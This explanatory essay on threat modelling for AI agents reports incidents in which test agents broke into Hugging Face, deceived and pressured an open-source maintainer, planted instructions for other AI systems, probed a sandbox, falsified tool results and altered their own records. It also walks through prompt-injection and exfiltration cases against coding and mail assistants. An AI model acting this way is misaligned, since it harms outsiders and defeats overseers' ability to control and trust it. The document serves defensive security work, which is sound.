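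The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any important removals. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had warnings it could have acted on. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and it shut that service down. It resumed its hacking tests two days later. Schwab's argument is strongest here because people at OpenAI chose the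 test, built the environment and restarted the testing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend) as of security.

Even if OpenAI is held responsible, the incident was an attack by outsiders from Hugging Face's side, not just a reliability problem. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but the company still had to replace passwords and investigate a break-in. It couldn't set the agents' permissions, and nobody had asked it to accept the risk.

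### Nineteen actions by agents under test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

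Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These shares are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI systems might read and obey them. For the operators of those systems, another operator's overreaching agent would then have been an outside attacker.

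AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The first action took place on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior".

AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. Agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior. AISI still doesn't know how far the agents understood that the people and projects were real.

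### From tests to ordinary use

The three first-hand accounts describe conditions that most users will never reproduce exactly.

| | OpenAI's contest entry | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Internal evaluation on a research problem | Test of hacking ability | Test of hacking ability |
| Model | A long-running model in limited internal use | Mainly an internal prototype trained to be persistent, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Seven models, with all 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
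| Safeguards | A sandbox, but no monitor of the whole session | No filters against hacking, and none of the system prompts or automatic review that customers get | No filters against hacking |
| Internet access | Blocked | Blocked | Open on purpose |
| Difficulty with the task | Two conflicting instructions about where to publish | About a fifth of the tasks never solved by any model | Hard challenges, with faulty prompts in some runs |

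These incidents are not enough to estimate how often a customer's agent will attack a stranger's systems. OpenAI later repeated part of its test with the instructions and harness that Codex customers get, and found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. Codex's automatic review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These figures are preliminary, and OpenAI is evaluating its own safeguards. Even if the figures are right, people who run thousands of agents will still see occasional failures.

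The missing filters also matter less for some harms than for others. A filter that recognises hacking can stop an agent from breaking into a server, but it is unlikely to stop an agent with a valid key from deleting a database, because administrators do this routinely.

Other test conditions are also common in ordinary work. Software projects often have missing files and broken settings that make a simple task impossible. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in a training run was given an ordinary office task that involved no hacking. It had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked documents, but it couldn't open them without internet access, so it tried and failed to compromise one of the few services it could reach. Many users also give their agents open internet access, and an agent that runs without a sandbox doesn't need to escape one.

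### Controls for hijacked and erring agents

The same measures can protect an operator against many attacks and accidents, because a harmful command does the same damage whatever caused it. But some defences work only against attacks or only against accidents.

| Control | Against a hijacked agent | Against an erring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that cover only what the task needs | Limit what the attacker can do | Limit what a mistaken command can do |
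| Backups that the agent can't reach | Allow recovery from sabotage | Allow recovery from an accident |
| A second person's review of irreversible changes | Can catch a harmful command | Can catch a harmful command |
| Monitoring of the whole session, with the power to pause it | Can interrupt an attack in progress | Can interrupt an agent that is going beyond its task |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Make it harder to steal data | Protect outsiders, but don't prevent deletions at permitted addresses |
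| Checks on who can message the agent | Keep out some attackers | Do nothing |
| Tasks that the agent can complete within its limits | Do little | Remove one reason to overstep |

The first two would have helped Grigorev most. A credential that couldn't delete the live database would have stopped the command whether it came from a planted instruction or a muddled clean-up, and a separate backup would have protected him from the loss of his snapshots. Other limits enforced outside the model also work regardless of what caused the command.

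An outside attacker has to find a way in, which an operator can make harder, but an agent that makes a mistake already has access to the operator's files and keys. OpenClaw's maintainers address identity first, but that step does nothing to prevent accidents, because the person giving the orders is authorized.

An incomplete list of forbidden commands can help prevent simple mistakes, but the operator can't rely on it once an agent starts to pursue a goal by unauthorised means. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, much as an attacker would. Unlike an outside attacker, such an agent already has the operator's authority when it starts searching for more.

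Operators also cannot assume that an agent without malicious instructions will leave an honest record. In AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after somebody publicly questioned the malicious code. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These trials were small, and the agents aimed to mislead the automatic scorer rather than people. But the false results could also mislead an investigator who relied on the transcripts, so operators need records that the agent cannot write to or alter, for accidents as well as attacks.

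## What a threat model for such an agent should contain

An operator needs to know what she is protecting and how it could be harmed before she can choose sensibly among these controls. The five parts of Goel's threat model would be enough for a password manager, but an agent also follows instructions, acts on other systems and keeps notes. Goel covers part of this separately by describing an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment it runs in and P the authority it holds. He says risk arises when P exceeds what the task needs and the tools in T let the agent use that excess authority in its actions.

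A fuller threat model has nine parts:

1. Assets: what the operator and other people could lose.
2. Principals: who may give the agent orders, and what each of them may ask for.
3. Sources: everything the agent reads, and who can write to it.
4. Actions: everything the agent can do, including whatever its actions set off.
5. Persistent state: anything that survives the end of a session.
6. Boundaries: limits that something other than the model enforces.
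7. Assumptions: what has to be true for those limits to work.
8. Exclusions: harms the limits don't cover, and who bears the loss from each.
9. Warning signs: what would show that an assumption is false.

### Filling in the parts

Some assets are easy to leave out of a threat model. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* list uncommitted work, source code and its history, secrets, outside accounts, time and budget. Access to a mailbox also puts other accounts at risk, because anyone who can read an account's password-reset email can often take over that account. The threat model should also include other people's systems, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

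For each principal, the operator should write down what that person may do directly and what the agent could do for them. Goel describes a company assistant with wide access to source code. An employee who can't open a repository can still get its contents by asking the assistant, because the assistant uses its own login. One remedy is a token that lets the agent act on behalf of the person asking, with only that person's rights.

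The list of sources should state who can write to each one, because a source's name may not make this clear. "The issue tracker" sounds internal, but on a public project anyone with a GitHub account can usually write there. The threat model should also cover the agent's own mistakes. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) includes them among its four classes of risk as "harmful misoperation".

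An action can trigger other actions that have more authority. In another of Goel's scenarios, an agent works in a sandbox but can start a project's automated build. The build runs elsewhere, with live passwords and permission to deploy, so the agent gains access it doesn't have in its sandbox. The operator should therefore list "start the build" as "deploy to live systems".

Persistent state is both a source of input and a target of the agent's actions, because the agent later reads what it has written there. In its February 2026 investigation, MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills the same way, with no trust levels or expiry. In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers at HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a script that planted instructions in its later system prompts. An attacker could then send the agent new commands from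 a remote server.

A threat model should list something as a boundary only if it holds no matter what the model outputs. In the words of the UT Austin slides, "A prompt-only defense asks the attacked component to police itself." An operator who relies on instructions or safety training should list them as assumptions instead.

An assumption is most useful if someone can test it. "The network is secure" is too vague. "Nobody outside this house can connect to the Gateway" is better because the operator can check it by trying to connect from a phone on another network. She can also leave a fake access key where only a hijacked agent would use it, with an alert that goes off if anyone tries it. In *OpenClaw Threat Model*, Huang (2026) lists the lack of monitoring for unusual behaviour as a gap in OpenClaw, which he says relied entirely on prevention. Someone also has to respond to warnings. OpenAI's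 monitoring flagged the ExploitGym run on 27 June, but staff saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI's guidance on opening links is a good model for how to state exclusions. OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address of a page it fetches. It then lists what the safeguard doesn't guarantee, such as that the page is trustworthy or that the site won't try to manipulate the user. OpenClaw's maintainers are less consistent. They state in their threat model that nothing is explicitly out of scope, but their trust model has a long list of findings they close without action. That list would be more useful if it included who could be harmed by each exclusion. For instance, if hostile users on a shared Gateway are out of scope, the person harmed may be a colleague whose conversations other users can read and who may have had no say in choosing the software.

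### Pairing sources with harmful actions

The lists of sources and actions are most useful together. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends source-sink analysis, a method from ordinary security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, the source could be an email that the agent reads, and the sink could be the agent's ability to send information to a third party.

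OpenAI combines this method with lessons from social engineering, because the most effective attacks it now sees resemble ordinary deception. In one example from 2025, an email about a company restructuring asked the reader to look up an employee's name and address, and said the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on that day's emails. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss such messages, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore wants agents to work within fixed limits, like a clerk who can pay out only up to a set amount.

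An operator can carry out the analysis in four steps:

1. List every input that an outsider can influence.
2. List every action that can do harm.
3. For each pair, assume that the model will obey whatever arrives in that input, and name the thing outside the model that would stop the action.
4. If nothing would stop it, the path is open. Close it, or record it as an exclusion and name who bears the loss.

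*m* sources and *n* harmful actions form *m* × *n* pairs. In an ordinary program, many of these pairs are impossible because the code passes each input only to certain functions. In an agent, nearly all of them are possible by default because all its inputs share one context. Removing an action eliminates *m* pairs, and removing a source eliminates *n*.

An approval prompt is a weak answer in the third step because it works only if the operator reads it. The number of open pairs doesn't measure risk, because an attacker needs only one and the damage from a pair can range from an untidy folder to the loss of a company's database. The count is still useful for comparing controls, and making the list can reveal a path nobody had considered.

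### The lethal trifecta as a special case

The "lethal trifecta" is a simpler test for one kind of harm, the theft of private data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one agent, because someone who controls the content can then trick the agent into sending them the data. In source-sink terms, the trifecta includes every untrusted source but only one kind of sink (sending data out) and one kind of asset (private data).

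Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The job often requires one of them, such as reading a stranger's code to review it, so the operator has to remove another. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison considers outside communication generally the easiest to remove.

But the cases he has collected show how hard it can be to find every way data can leave. Claude Cowork could contact only a list of approved sites, which included Anthropic's API. Researchers at Prompt Armor planted an instruction containing an attacker's Anthropic API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images whose web addresses carried stolen data, which leaked when the user opened the messages.

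A third case involved Claude's web tool, which could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer one letter at a time. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

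The trifecta also doesn't cover harms in which no data leaves the machine. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a user asks her agent to summarise new mail, and a fake delivery notice contains hidden instructions to free up disk space by deleting as many files as possible. The attacker needs a source and a shell, but doesn't need to read anything private or receive anything back, so cutting off outgoing connections wouldn't save the files. Other harms the trifecta omits are sabotaged code, wasted money and mistakes the agent makes on its own.

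Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these harms. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The third property includes deleting files because that changes state.

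In a comment on his post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison argues that an agent with A and C, a combination Meta's rule permits, can do harm even without access to anything private. Meta's example of that combination is a research assistant that fills in web forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses. A planted instruction could lead it to post abuse on a stranger's site. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

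### A coding agent reviewing an unfamiliar repository

Suppose a developer is considering a small open-source library by someone she doesn't know. She asks the coding agent on her laptop to read the repository, run the tests and tell her whether the library looks safe. At first, the agent runs under her own account without a sandbox.

She then adds two controls. The first is a disposable virtual machine that contains a copy of the repository but none of her files or logins. The second is a block on every network connection from the virtual machine except one to the model's provider, which goes through a proxy. She installs the library's packages before turning on the block.

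| Part | This deployment |
|---|---|
| Assets | Her keys, logins and other files; any software that might use the library; other people's systems |
| Principals | The developer alone |
| Sources | Repository files (written by contributors); GitHub issues and comments (anyone with an account); test output (whoever wrote the tests); packages the library needs (their authors); web pages (anyone) |
| Harmful actions | Contact an outside system, to send it data or attack it; use her logins; change or delete her other files; leave something on the laptop that runs later; alter the copy of the repository; give her a false verdict |
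| Persistent state | At first, her shell settings and the agent's notes and saved sessions; later, only what she copies out of the virtual machine |
| Boundaries | The virtual machine and the proxy |
| Assumptions | Code can't escape the virtual machine; the proxy adds her key for the model and rejects requests with any other key |
| Exclusions | A false verdict, at a cost to her and the users of her software; a flaw in the virtual machine, at a cost to her |
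| Warning signs | Someone uses a fake key that she left in the virtual machine; the proxy records attempts to reach other addresses |

These counts are illustrative, since someone else might divide the lists differently. Five sources and six harmful actions make 30 pairs. The virtual machine removes three actions, because it holds none of her logins or other files and she deletes it afterwards. That leaves 15 pairs. The network limit removes a fourth action and two sources, because the agent can no longer reach web pages or GitHub comments. Three sources and two actions remain, which make six pairs.

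The UT Austin slides describe an attack that would suit this job. A comment in a test file tells AI reviewers to upload a private SSH key, supposedly because the build system needs a "diagnostics bundle". Restoring a backup of the project can't undo the leak. The developer's virtual machine contains no real key, and the proxy blocks the attacker's address.

The virtual machine's network limit also stops an attack that Willison thinks a command classifier would miss. A malicious package could include instructions to run `uvx fetch-model-files` before the tests, which would download and run another package that steals all the data it can find. The network limit blocks that download. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison isn't sure how any version of Claude Code's auto mode could prevent the attack.

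The most important of the six remaining pairs for this job is that planted text could lead the agent to declare a malicious library safe. Neither control prevents that, because the agent has to be able to report its findings. The developer can delete the altered copy of the repository and download a fresh one, but she shouldn't install the library just because the agent approved it. She should read the riskiest parts herself, such as installation scripts and any code that contacts the network.

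### An assistant that receives messages and holds mail credentials

A second operator runs an OpenClaw-style assistant on a small computer at home. She gives it orders by WhatsApp, and a few colleagues she has approved can message it too. It has her email login, browses the web and runs commands. She hasn't installed any third-party skills.

When she approves a colleague, she in effect lets him direct an agent that can read her mail, though she thinks of the colleagues as people who might ask about her calendar. Her assets include her correspondence, her reputation and every account whose password somebody could reset by email. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward password-reset messages to an attacker and then delete them from the inbox.

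She also adds two controls. First, she moves the mail login to a small program that runs under a separate account. The program lets the assistant read and search mail and write drafts, but not send or delete anything or change the mailbox's settings. She sends finished drafts herself. Second, she splits the assistant into two agents. One works with email and can only write drafts and report to her. The other handles chat, web pages and commands but can't read email.

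The table shows which control closes each path from a source to a harmful action.

| Source | Send email | Delete email or set up forwarding | Message other people | Open a web address | Run a command | Change saved notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, from anyone | Mail program | Mail program | Split | Split | Split | Split |
| Chat, from approved colleagues | Mail program | Mail program | Open | Open | Open | Open |
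| Web pages, from anyone | Mail program | Mail program | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Saved notes, which may contain text from any source | Mail program | Mail program | Open | Open | Open | Open |

These counts are also illustrative. The mail program closes eight of the original assistant's 24 open pairs, leaving 16, and the split closes another four, leaving 12.

The split works only if the email agent can't pass text to the other one. If they share notes, a stranger's email can influence a note that later influences a shell command, so the operator has to trace paths through saved state as well as direct ones. By default, OpenClaw lets unsandboxed agents message one another and read one another's sessions. The operator would have to turn that off or give each agent its own Gateway.

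Even then, a malicious web page could lead the second agent to run commands, as in HiddenLayer's attack. She should next sandbox those commands, or she could remove the shell if she rarely uses it. She should also restrict the agent's messages, which she can do by confining them to the current conversation. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent with the messaging tool send messages across conversations and chat services, so text from one service could lead it to contact people on another.

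Her plan depends on three assumptions:

- The second agent's account can't open the mail program's files. Otherwise its shell could read the password.
- The people she approved still control their chat accounts.
- She reads each draft and checks its recipient before sending it.

The third is the least reliable, since reviewing drafts can become as routine as answering approval prompts. Warning signs include a draft to someone she has never written to, a login from an unfamiliar place, and requests the mail program refused.

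She still has to exclude some harms. An email could lead the first agent to give her a false summary, and she would face the consequences of acting on it. If a flaw in the mail program exposed her inbox, the people who had written to her would also be harmed, though they never agreed to let an agent read their emails.

The mail program protects against accidents better than the split does. It prevents an agent from deleting the wrong conversation even when nobody has attacked it. With the split, the second agent can still run a mistaken command when the operator herself gives the order.

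### What the published frameworks add

Several organisations publish frameworks that can help an operator or developer fill in these parts. OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its list of web security risks, released a list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten categories:

1. Goal hijacking
2. Tool misuse
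3. Abuse of identity and privilege
4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Poisoning of memory and context
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of human trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

The last two are useful additions to a source-sink table. The ninth covers the false verdict in the laptop example, and the tenth covers agents that pursue their own course without an attacker. The launch post says the risks "are not theoretical", but it names incidents for all but the third, seventh, eighth and ninth categories. OWASP describes the list as a starting point. It is the same for every deployment, so an operator still has to work out who can write to her inbox and what would stop the agent from acting on their instructions.

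MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model to the surrounding market for plugins and skills. When Huang applied it to OpenClaw's code in February 2026, he listed more than thirty threats and rated the severity of each. He usually named the affected code, so a developer can check many of his claims directly. He also noted that OpenClaw lacked regular safety testing.

His mitigations are harder to use because they mix existing controls with recommendations, such as requiring signed plugins. He rates prompt injection through chat messages as critical, and his measures against it include cleaning the input, switching to another model and periodically summarising the conversation. These may reduce the number of successful attacks, but they don't limit the damage from one that succeeds. The layers can also split a single attack. A hostile chat message appears under the model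 layer, while the command it triggers appears under the agent framework, with different mitigations.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, arranged by the attacker's aim at each stage. It helps most with attacks that combine several steps. In one of its OpenClaw case studies, the victim clicks a link to a malicious page, which connects to the Gateway on her machine. The attacker can then turn off confirmation prompts, leave the sandbox and run commands on the host. MITRE also lists data destruction as a possible result, a harm that the trifecta leaves out.

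In its investigation, MITRE added seven techniques and noted whether people had demonstrated each type of attack or used it in practice. But it listed the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation" for malicious links, changes to the agent's configuration and sandbox escapes, which are the main steps in the one-click attack. A catalogue of attack techniques is also little help with accidents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly been gathering views and planning guidance. In January, NIST (2026) asked for advice on securing agents against hijacking, backdoors and other attacks. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, the request also covered harm that occurs without malicious input, such as when an agent meets the literal terms of a goal but defeats its purpose. *Summary Analysis of Responses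 to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting for agents.

NIST is also planning "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. Its concept paper proposes overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but an outline that NIST circulated for comment by February 2026 dealt with predictive AI. The responses and plans identify what work is needed, but an operator can't yet use them as a checklist for an agent with a shell.

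None of the four replaces the source-sink table, because only someone who knows the deployment can fill it in. An operator could make the table first, then use OWASP's categories to look for missing harms and ATLAS to look for multi-step routes. Huang's analysis is more useful to OpenClaw's developers, who can check his claims against the current code.

### Questions for critics and developers

Before calling a behaviour a flaw, a critic should be able to answer these questions:

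1. Who supplied the text or command, and could that person already do the same thing without the agent?
2. Which source led to which action, and was the path open under the default settings?
3. Which limit failed, and where did the developers promise to enforce it?
4. Who suffered the loss, and had they accepted the risk?
5. How often did the attack work, with which model, and over how many attempts?

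OpenClaw's maintainers treat the third question as decisive. In their reporting rules, copied in the software package *moe-reference 1.3.5*, they also ask reporters to state that the finding doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing a Gateway. A critic who can't name a broken limit should present her case as an argument against the design.

Developers should answer a different set of questions before calling a behaviour intended:

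1. Did the operator ask for this action, or for a task that clearly includes it?
2. Would somebody who had seen only the setup screens expect it?
3. Does another part of the product depend on the limit that the attacker got past?
4. Who bears the loss, and when did they agree to it?
5. Could the product close this path by default and let the people who need it open it?
6. Is the behaviour intended, or do the developers merely know about it?

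Developers sometimes give conflicting answers to the last question. Willison quotes a researcher who reported in 2025 that Google's coding tool Antigravity could leak data through images. The researcher said Google had marked the report as intended behaviour, but Google's page for bug hunters listed data leaks through prompt injection in Antigravity as a known issue it was working to fix. Operators need to know which answer applies, because they can expect a fix for a known issue but have to plan permanently around intended behaviour.
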